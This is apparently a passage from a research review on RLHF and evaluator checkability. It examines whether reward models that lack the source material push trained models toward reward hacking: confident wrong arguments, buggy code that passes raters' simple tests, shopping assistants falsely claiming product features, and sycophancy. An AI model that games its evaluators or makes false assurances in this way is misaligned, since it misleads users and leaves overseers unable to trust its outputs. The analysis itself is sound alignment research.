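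The policy's input contained little more, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. In their reruns of the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time however long it trains, so the flat accuracy was poor evidence about what RLHF normally does.

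They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. Both the policy and the reward model received the whole story, which required a longer input, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to favour quotations that matched the story exactly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

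| Setup | What the policy saw | What the reward model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, rerun | Start of the story | No story | Reward rose, accuracy fell somewhat |
| New model and prompts | Start of the story | No story | Accuracy stayed near chance, without the earlier fall |
| New model and prompts | Whole story | Whole story | Accuracy rose to 72% |

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. The middle row shows that, by this definition, it had disappeared before they restored the story, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed it. But on a two-option test, accuracy near 50% can't fall much unless the policy systematically picks wrong answers. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed there, the policy was still reward hacking in the broader sense of raising its score without becoming more correct. Restoring the story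 clearly let accuracy rise.

### Was the missing story a mistake?

In a reply published with the forum version of the critique (2025), Wen and colleagues said they had left the story out deliberately. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document, so a realistic reward model should lack that information too. They added that popular training software commonly truncates inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

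The argument about time is a good one for raters, since plenty of real feedback comes from people who have not opened the source. But a rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, and these reward models could not look anything up. The earlier work that the reply cites as a precedent also gave its judges help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The limits of human raters also do not justify hiding the story from the policy, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document.

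Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the beginning of the story. A reader could therefore easily take the omission for shorthand.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also retrained their models in the original paper with a reward for true correctness, which meant choosing the right answer on the reading task and passing every test on the programming task. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the ordinary rewards. On the reading task, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. If these runs cut the stories in the same way, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps because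 some wrong options look wrong without the passage.

This control also doesn't isolate the effect of checkability. A reward for correctness doesn't depend on the argument, so it removes any preference for persuasive writing along with the ignorance of the facts. Informed people might still prefer a persuasive argument for its own sake.

### What the two studies show together

The repaired experiment fits the hypothesis, since the policy stopped gaining from empty persuasion and started gaining from accuracy once the facts were available. But the repair gave the facts to both the policy and the evaluator, and either change could have contributed to the result.

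In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the two obstacles identifiability, which is whether the evaluator can recognise a correct response, and reachability, which is whether the policy can produce one. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct response only 8% of the time, so even a perfect evaluator usually has no correct response to reward. Reachability is a different problem on a two-option question, where the policy guesses right half the time. An informed evaluator can reward the correct guesses, but the policy can't learn from them how to find answers in a story it has not read.

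*ContextRL* gives both the reward model and the policy more information. The reward model compares each response with a full worked solution instead of just the final answer, which helps it reject correct answers reached by bad reasoning. When every attempt at a question fails, the policy gets a report of its mistakes and tries again. The trained 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version on questions about images, but we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the improvement came from the better-informed evaluator.

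The informative run missing from the reading task is one in which the policy has the whole story and the reward model has none of it. The hypothesis is about this situation. The policy could answer correctly, but it might still learn that a well-written wrong argument gets the same reward.

The re-examination also covered only one of the three original settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They measured accuracy but not how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. This matters because accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together. Suppose raters still accepted 70% of wrong answers, as they did after the original training with the general reward. Accepted errors would make up 35% of all answers at 50% accuracy and about 20% at 72% accuracy. Users would be much better off overall, but they would still be just as likely to accept a wrong answer when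 they met one.

So the critique removes most of the support the reading results gave to a claim about ordinary RLHF. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF leaves raters' judgement intact, and it accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Programs that pass the easy tests

The programming result holds up better against the critique. Wen and colleagues based the reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest official tests, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 with true correctness. The evaluator here sees some of the facts, because it has the results of two genuine tests out of an average of 34.

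Such a reward should still improve correctness. Every correct program passes the easy tests, so correctness and the reward covary positively whenever some programs are correct and some fail them. Suppose 30% of the base policy's programs for a problem are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the easy tests, and 50% fail them. At β = 0.25, the trained policy's programs would be 59% correct, 39% wrong but passing, and 2% failing. The share of wrong programs that pass would rise from 29% to 96%, so the easy tests would detect few of the remaining errors.

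In the experiment, raters did get worse at finding errors, but correctness hardly improved, so reweighting the base policy's programs can't be the whole explanation. Many problems may have been too hard for the policy ever to solve, or what it learned on about 2,000 training problems may not have carried over to new ones.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every one of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's usually failed the first. In one case, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed 26.8% of the official tests, after rejecting one from the starting model that passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for, such as reading past the end of a list.

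Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests, which the code passed. But the reward did not depend on readability, so raters' preferences can't have directly made the programs harder to read. Chandna and colleagues point to a possible technical cause. The experiment's code cut off outputs at 384 tokens, which favours dense programs, and it also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

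With only ten raters, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In the control run, where the reward required every test to pass, correctness improved and raters became better calibrated. Both runs used an automatic reward that ignored style, so comparing them isolates the effect of more complete checking better than the reading task does. The comparison shows that fuller checks produce better programs and fewer deceptive errors, but not whether they would make human raters less drawn to confident or lengthy writing, because neither reward favored such writing.

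### Feedback after the purchase

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the study that trained the assistants in the simulated shop, also tried changing when customers give feedback. Its premise is that the value of advice usually depends on what happens afterwards. A customer who rates an assistant straight after the conversation has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant's own claims influence that prediction. The problem of partly informed raters therefore includes facts that do not exist yet, as well as hidden facts about what the model did.

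An alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the evaluation until after the purchase. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The evaluator then learns whether the item has the feature the customer needed before comparing the service of two shops. This information comes from outside the conversation, so the assistant can't improve its score by describing the item falsely.

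Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and evaluator, and the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the item they bought lacked the required feature. If the item had the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B.

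| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, although nearly all customers gave top marks. Customers would have done better buying nothing. When feedback came after the outcome, average benefit became positive under both training methods. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

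Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, asked the assistant about the products, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the assistant immediately, and buyers rated it again after learning whether the product had that feature.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
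|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost identically before they knew the outcome. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with their eventual outcomes. A preference dataset of such ratings would contain hardly any evidence that one assistant was harming its customers.

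This experiment is better evidence on checkability than the repaired reading task because the researchers changed what the evaluator knew while keeping the starting model, the training method and the assistant's product information the same. False assurances decreased, as the hypothesis predicts.

One reason for caution is that the training feedback came from an AI model, although its choices matched the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked. The test with 200 people used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, so the result depends on fewer independent cases than the number of participants suggests. The main measurements concern a false claim about one feature and do not show whether the assistant's replies also became shorter or less confident in tone.

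In the main version of the method, evaluators learn about the item the customer bought but not about the alternatives. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant's list showed them on a $950 model and a $770 model. The assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told the customer that a $584 model had them too. The one trained with hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only suitable option. That was also false, since the $770 model had the racks, but an evaluator who learns only that the $950 model has them will be satisfied. This single example suggests that the misleading part of an answer can move to whatever the evaluator still can't see.

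Waiting longer reveals more, at least in theory. The researchers prove that if evaluators see N further steps, the missing future can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. For the ibuprofen user, feedback the next morning would show whether the back pain had eased. Damage to the kidneys might take months to appear, and the user might never connect it with the advice.

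Simulation is meant to avoid the wait, but it requires a model that can predict the outcome. In the shop, the simulator only had to report a product feature, and even the small assistant's own model gave a positive benefit (0.12 with PPO). Predicting a drug interaction is much harder. A simulator that cannot predict the interaction would return the same reassuring outcome whether or not the answer included the warning.

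### Showing the answer only to the evaluator

In an early experiment, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*) trained a model to answer questions about pictures. Human raters had compared responses with the picture in view, under instructions to put accuracy first. A reward model trained on their choices was still poor at detecting false descriptions, so the researchers trained another on the same choices and gave it written captions of the picture as well. The policy did not receive the captions.

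With the ordinary reward model, the score on a general benchmark rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but the score on a hallucination benchmark stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones. With a reward model that was given the captions, the general score was 94.1 and the hallucination score was 2.1. This version also penalized length and wrong multiple-choice answers. Because short or evasive answers can do well on the hallucination benchmark, the penalties could account for some or all of the small gain on its 96 questions. Still, informed raters are not enough if the reward model lacks the information they had.

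The experiment that varies the evaluator's knowledge most cleanly uses school mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model solve problems while the same model, acting as evaluator, answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". Without seeing any correct answers, the model improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. An evaluator that isn't given the correct answers can therefore still guide training well when it can check the work itself.

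When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as the claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and repeated the final answer excessively. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases raised the reward from most of them.

Rentschler and Roberts then added the correct answer to the evaluator's prompt for some of the problems and left the policy's prompt unchanged. Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had the answer for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when it had the answer for 1%. This is what the hypothesis predicts when the evaluator can check. It also answers the objection to the repaired reading task, since here the policy was given no new information about the problems.

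Surprisingly, 1% was nearly enough, which may be because the reward is a logarithm. Suppose an empty assurance raises an uninformed evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%. That adds about 0.095 to the reward. An evaluator that knows the answer is wrong might give "Yes" a probability of one in 10,000, which lowers the reward by about 9.2 compared with a correct answer. If the evaluator knows the answer on 1% of problems, the average gain over all problems is 0.094 and the average loss is 0.092, so they almost cancel. A reward capped between 0 and 1 would not allow such a large penalty, and a human rater who knows the answer on one problem in a hundred would have far less influence.

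This evidence is limited because the evaluator was an AI model, the problems had short numerical answers, and the collapse appeared only after training well past the point of best accuracy. Unlike these problems, the question of how much detail a worried patient needs has no answer key.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would combine the human raters of the original reading study with the single change that Rentschler and Roberts made. Every policy would start from the same model and receive the full source document for each question. Raters would judge the same pairs of responses but would be randomly assigned to see either the relevant part of the source or an equally long but irrelevant text, so that both groups spent the same time reading.

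The reward model's access to the source should vary separately from the raters':

| Raters have the source | Reward model has the source | What the run would test |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | How far the policy moves when nobody can check |
| Yes | No | Whether better choices help a reward model that can't check |
| No | Yes | Whether a reward model can learn to check from uninformed choices |
| Yes | Yes | How much movement remains when both can check |

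Researchers would train several policies in each condition and compare them at the same β and again at the same KL divergence, because an unchanged preference for confidence can have a larger effect when the policy's total movement is fixed. They would measure accuracy, length, hedging, stated confidence and the position of important warnings. They would also measure compliance with a requested format, which every rater can check in every condition. New raters would then judge the wrong answers, because only their judgments can show whether those answers have become more convincing.

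If the hypothesis is right, length and confidence should grow much less when both the raters and the reward model have the source, while format compliance should change about equally in all four conditions. If length and confidence grow just as much when both have the source, raters probably like them for their own sake. If they grow less only when the reward model has the source, the problem lies mainly in how the reward model learns from raters' choices.

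The first stage would need no training. Researchers could compare how often informed and uninformed raters choose the more confident of two equally accurate responses. They would need about 1,600 independent judgements from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%. Even a 55% preference would matter, because in the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, which at β = 0.25 would raise the share of confident responses from 50% to 69%.

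## Do checkable dimensions move as much?

Testing the word "mostly" in the hypothesis requires comparing how far training moves the dimensions raters can check with how far it moves those they cannot. The evidence on length, confidence and framing covers only the second group. Anyone can check whether a response has the requested number of paragraphs or refuses a request, and a rater with the source text can check whether a summary adds something the source lacks. If training moves these checkable dimensions just as far, "mostly" is wrong, no matter how long and confident responses become.

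### Constraints and invented facts in InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the method that most later developers copied. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked responses to train a reward model for PPO. Contractors also noted whether responses to new prompts obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. In closed-domain tasks such as summarization, they noted whether a response contained information that was not in the supplied text.

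InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in two dimensions that are about as checkable as any. It obeyed constraints more often, though the paper plots this result without listing the rates. It also invented information less often, in 21% of closed-domain responses compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimization. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post announcing the models, gives the rate of invention as 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT. Preference optimization seems to have at least doubled an error that raters could check, whether the final rate was 17% or the paper's 21%.

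One possible reason is that contractors put helpfulness first when they judged responses for training, and put truthfulness first only in the final evaluations, so a generally useful response could win in training despite an invented detail. The reward model also had only 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, so it may have missed inventions that people caught. Finally, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because that training started from a model that had made two passes over the example answers, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the fine-tuned model in the comparison had made 16 passes.

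The largest model's reading comprehension score also fell, from 57.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 43.7 after PPO. The test was SQuADv2, in which the model must answer questions from a supplied passage or reply that the answer isn't there. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks, and wordiness may explain part of the fall. Mixing pretraining text into PPO training, as OpenAI did for the final InstructGPT, raised the score to 59.9.

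Performance on TruthfulQA, which is harder for raters to check, improved much more. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack, and raters may share them. For the largest model, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 27% after supervised fine-tuning to 69% in the final version. About half of that gain came from a drop in true but uninformative answers, from 24% to 2%, and raters can easily see when an answer is uninformative. The rest came from a drop in false answers, from 49% to 29%.

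### Exam scores and calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained model with the final one on the multiple-choice sections of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, with chemistry rising by 13 percentage points and calculus falling by 9, though scores on short exams can change that much largely by chance.

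The flat average is weak evidence about raters. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check with a key, but OpenAI did no training specifically for these exams, so the reward may hardly have depended on such answers. Both versions also had worked examples in the prompt, which showed the pretrained model what kind of answer to give. Without such examples, a pretrained model looks much worse. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Part of any gain over a pretrained model therefore comes from learning to treat the prompt as a request.

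Calibration did get worse. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to answer options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much poorer after post-training. Raters never see these probabilities, so they can't have rewarded the change directly.

Under the reweighting formula, calibration could worsen while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the base policy gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30% on a set of questions, and A is correct on 70% of them. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B on every question and β is 1, the trained policy gives A 86%. A was already the model's first choice, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the model is now overconfident.

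OpenAI built a check on refusals into the reward by having GPT-4 itself classify responses against a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style or an evasive one. The final model complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That is a large change in something a classifier can check, but GPT-3.5 is an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

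### Measuring the preference stage alone

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train one fine-tuned model, Tülu 2 13B, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested every version on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Truthfulness and instruction following improved most, by over 8 points with the best data. Factual knowledge, measured with MMLU, stayed within a point of its starting level with every dataset. Raters can't easily check factual knowledge without looking things up, so a dimension doesn't necessarily move just because it is hard to check.

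In the instruction-following category, one benchmark, IFEval, uses a program to check whether responses follow commands such as "write in more than 400 words". The other two are versions of AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares whole responses. A rise in the category's score could therefore come from better compliance or from other changes that affect the judge's choices.

The largest change in any category was a fall in safety, which combines a test for toxic language with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Safety started at 91.8% and stayed near that level with most datasets, but dropped to 67.3% and 58.1% with two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena users. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers generally preferred more toxic responses. Users can easily see that a model has stopped refusing, but they may not see the harm its answers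 do to others.

More recent studies report clearer gains in compliance. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO to supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Truthfulness, reasoning and especially instruction following improved, with a best IFEval score of 81.5%. The average score on a general leaderboard rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points. One likely reason for the clearer gains is that developers had begun to target compliance. *Tulu 3* (2024) observes that earlier open models did well on chat evaluations but lagged on IFEval and mathematics, and it set out to close that gap. Preference pairs like Lambert's goldfish poems, where only one poem follows the constraint, reward compliance directly.

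Training that rewards refusals can also fail to increase them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, yet it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. This test rules out a large change but not a small one, since a model that refused 17% of the time would produce the same result about once in 20 tries.

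Agreement with users moved much further in OLMo 3 7B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and remained high through the next training stage. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by only 2.2 points at the preference stage, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

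The table collects these results. Except where it names GPT-3 or the pretrained GPT-4, the starting point is a model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Dimension and model | Could raters check it? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying constraints, GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Yes | Improved |
| Inventing facts with the source supplied, GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Yes | 41.4% → 17.2% |
| Inventing facts with the source supplied, InstructGPT | Yes | 7.8% → 17.2% |
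| True and informative answers, InstructGPT | Partly | 27% → 69% |
| Exam accuracy, pretrained to final GPT-4 | With an answer key | 73.7% → 74.0% |
| Calibration, pretrained to final GPT-4 | No, because it was invisible | Worse |
| Factual knowledge, Tülu 2 with AI preferences | With research | 55.4% → 55.3% |
| Reasoning, Tülu 2 with AI preferences | Often | 47.8% → 50.9% |
| Truthfulness, Tülu 2 with AI preferences | Partly | 56.6% → 69.3% |
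| Safety, Tülu 2 with AI preferences | Mostly | 91.8% → 91.9% |
| Safety, Tülu 2 with Chatbot Arena votes (2024) | Mostly | 91.8% → 58.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests, Portuguese 1B model | Yes | None in 16 after training |
| Sycophantic agreement, OLMo 3 7B | Partly | More than doubled |

Both checkable and uncheckable dimensions sometimes moved a lot and sometimes didn't move at all. The table doesn't support a simple rule that training leaves checkable dimensions unchanged.

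### Putting the changes on one scale

We can't tell from these numbers which kind of dimension moves more, because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing in each of them. We also can't compare them with the share of a reward gain that length explains, because that is a share of the score and not a change in behaviour. How far a score can move also depends on where it starts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.8% on IFEval for its best model, so the next round of training can add at most 6.2 points but could subtract far more.

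Other training stages make the comparison harder still. The share of responses rated appropriate for a customer assistant rose from 81.1% for GPT-3 to 88.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 90.2% for InstructGPT, so most of the improvement came before any training on preferences. A gain from one stage can also disappear by the end of training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more supervised fine-tuning substantially raised a Qwen3 model's scores, but its scores after reinforcement learning stayed the same.

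The common scale suggested earlier is fairer. It uses the standard deviation (SD) among the base policy's responses to the same prompt:

standardized change = (average after − average before) / SD under the base policy

For a dimension that a response either has or lacks, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that have it. A change of five percentage points is therefore larger in standard deviations when p starts at 5% than when it starts at 50%.

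Ivison and colleagues report percentage points, as do the other benchmark studies in the table. Wang and colleagues expressed lost quality in standard deviations in their rent-seeking experiments, but as a single overall score. Still, Ivison and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. They applied best-of-N selection to Tülu 2 with N = 16, so every benchmark had the same base policy and the same amount of selection. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models learned from the same AI preferences.

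| Benchmark | Before | 13B reward model | 70B reward model | Standardized change, 13B | Standardized change, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 37.2% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| IFEval (verifiable instructions) | 43.4% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AlpacaEval 1 (AI judge) | 78.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
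| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge) | 5.0% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Scores on IFEval, the easiest benchmark to check, moved least. But correctness in mathematics and programming moved about as much as the judge's overall preference in AlpacaEval 1, and it moved more with the larger reward model. AlpacaEval 2 scores moved most, partly because that benchmark compares responses against a stronger baseline model, so the starting win rate was only 5%. The same improvement in responses can therefore look more than twice as large against a different baseline.

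Changes in yes-or-no dimensions can also be compared in odds, because a fixed reward for a feature multiplies its odds by the same factor whatever its starting rate. With the 70B reward model, the odds of a correct mathematics answer rose by a factor of 2.4, while the odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.3 on AlpacaEval 1 and 5.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Mathematics improved more than AlpacaEval 1 in standard deviations but less in odds, so any claim about what "mostly" changes needs a stated scale.

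These figures also understate some of the changes because they divide by too large a spread. The formula should use only the spread within each prompt, but published averages combine it with the spread between prompts. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest averages 50%, but its accuracy on any one problem never varies, so selecting among its answers to that problem cannot improve accuracy. The understatement is especially large in mathematics, where some problems are far harder than others.

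Neither version of AlpacaEval isolates a cue such as length or tone, so the most important comparison is still missing. Making it for length requires knowing the standard deviation of the base policy's response lengths. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on WebGPT, responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens. That is 2.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 50 tokens and 1.3 if it was 100, and either would exceed every change in the table above. On Stack, responses grew by 54 tokens, which would be about 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 100, close to the change in programming. Those policies were trained with PPO, which can move a model further than picking the best of 16 responses, so the comparison would not be fair even if the standard deviations were known.

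### Is it only the reward?

A rival explanation is that optimization moves whatever the reward favours and the policy can easily change. On this view, raters' ability to check a dimension matters only through its effect on the reward, as in the covariance rule.

Several results fit the rival explanation well. Safety collapsed when the voters apparently preferred unsafe responses. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. It answered a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed by saying there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. For OLMo 3's Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths in the preference data to encourage concise answers, and the answers stayed concise through later reinforcement learning. It is hard to verify whether hedges or extra words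 improve an answer, yet both changed as the developers' instructions or data would suggest.

OLMo 3's sycophancy is harder to blame on raters who couldn't check the responses. For 125,000 of its preference pairs, the developers marked the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without anyone comparing the two. DPO on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than DPO on pairs that a GPT judge had labelled.

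How much a dimension moves also depends on how easily it can change. Anyone can count the sentences in a summary, but InstructGPT still struggled to write one of a specified length. One of Ivison and colleagues' datasets paired correct mathematics solutions with incorrect ones, so its labels tracked correctness directly, but reasoning scores rose by only 1.9 points. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that accuracy on one test rose from 72.9% to 79.4%, or about 0.15 standard deviations, after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A small change in correctness is therefore poor evidence that the evaluator couldn't recognise correct answers.

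In the Manacá experiment, the reason was probably a lack of variation. When a model almost never refuses, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so optimization has hardly anything to amplify. The developers similarly blame the model's strong tendency to comply, along with the small dataset.

The two explanations are compatible if the hypothesis is about where rewards come from. Like the weak checker in the worked example, raters who can't check correctness reward it less. To test this, researchers would measure how strongly each dimension covaries with the reward, use that to forecast how much the dimension moves, and see whether checkability predicts any of the forecast error. The rule implies that it shouldn't. They would also need to show that the rewards depend more on cues when raters are less able to check. Benchmark scores alone can't show this because they don't measure how much reward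 each dimension received.

Comparing the two reward models in the best-of-16 experiment comes closest to a test of this. Both were trained on the same preferences, but the larger one was presumably better at recognising correct work. Replacing the smaller one with it added 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.9 in programming, but only 1.0 and 1.9 on the two versions of AlpacaEval. When Ivison and colleagues trained policies with PPO, the larger model again helped mathematics more, adding 5 points there and 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2. But a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on a broader mixture of preferences lowered the mathematics score by 1.5 points relative to the small model and raised AlpacaEval 2 by 5.5, so size alone evidently doesn't make a reward model favour correct work.

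The dimensions diverged more clearly with longer training. Ivison and colleagues trained their best model for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Scores on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, peaked halfway through the first pass. Scores on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, peaked at the end of that pass. Both then declined while AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, so AlpacaEval 2 alone would not have revealed the decline. Weakening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered mathematics scores. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so the continued rise partly reflects that overlap.

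## Can raters be given the means to check?

If raters reward cues because they can't check the substance, developers can penalise each cue, as with the per-token penalty on length, or help raters check. The hypothesis implies that helping raters should work better than penalising cues. A length penalty would shorten the ibuprofen answer but might leave its false explanation in place. Nobody seems to have trained one policy each way and compared them. Most of the evidence is about how much help improves raters' judgements, and only some is about how much it improves the trained policy.

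The kind of help needed differs between the dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Length | Is each addition true, relevant and needed? |
| Hedging | Is the model unreliable on this question? |
| Displayed confidence | How often is the model right when it sounds this sure? |
| Framing | Is the premise of the question sound? |
| Emphasis | What would a complete answer contain, and what matters most in it? |

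Looking up the facts settles only part of the question about length, and little of the questions about hedging and confidence.

### Critics that point out errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-class model called CriticGPT to write critiques of Python code. Raters may be unable to check critiques too, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one. With the description, raters could tell whether a critique had found the bug, and they agreed with one another more than they did without it. OpenAI then trained the critic on these ratings with PPO.

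Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help, typically spending 50 minutes on an example, and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although McAleese and colleagues plot the detection rates without listing them. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unaided people 63% of the time. They preferred reviews by people who started from CriticGPT's comments to those of unaided people 60% of the time. People who had CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, and they reported more invented or trivial problems than unaided people but fewer than CriticGPT.

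The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A persuasive critique could also lead a person to rate an answer lower than it deserves.

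Critiques did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems, where they had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct programs for these problems, and a single critique couldn't spot the bugs in the incorrect ones. This is worrying because training also searches through many responses for ones that evaluators accept. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with the critic's help.

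A critic can point out an omission, such as a missing kidney warning, as well as an error, if it has learned that the warning matters. Emphasis is harder to check. In one published example, CriticGPT found a real security flaw but overstated the severity of other problems, and a rater would need to know the subject to rank the problems by severity.

### Evidence without a verdict

Help can also mislead raters when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help from an AI fact-checker on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Only one significantly improved raters' accuracy overall. It showed search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict.

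When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% in the cases the AI got right, but significantly lowered it in the cases it got wrong.

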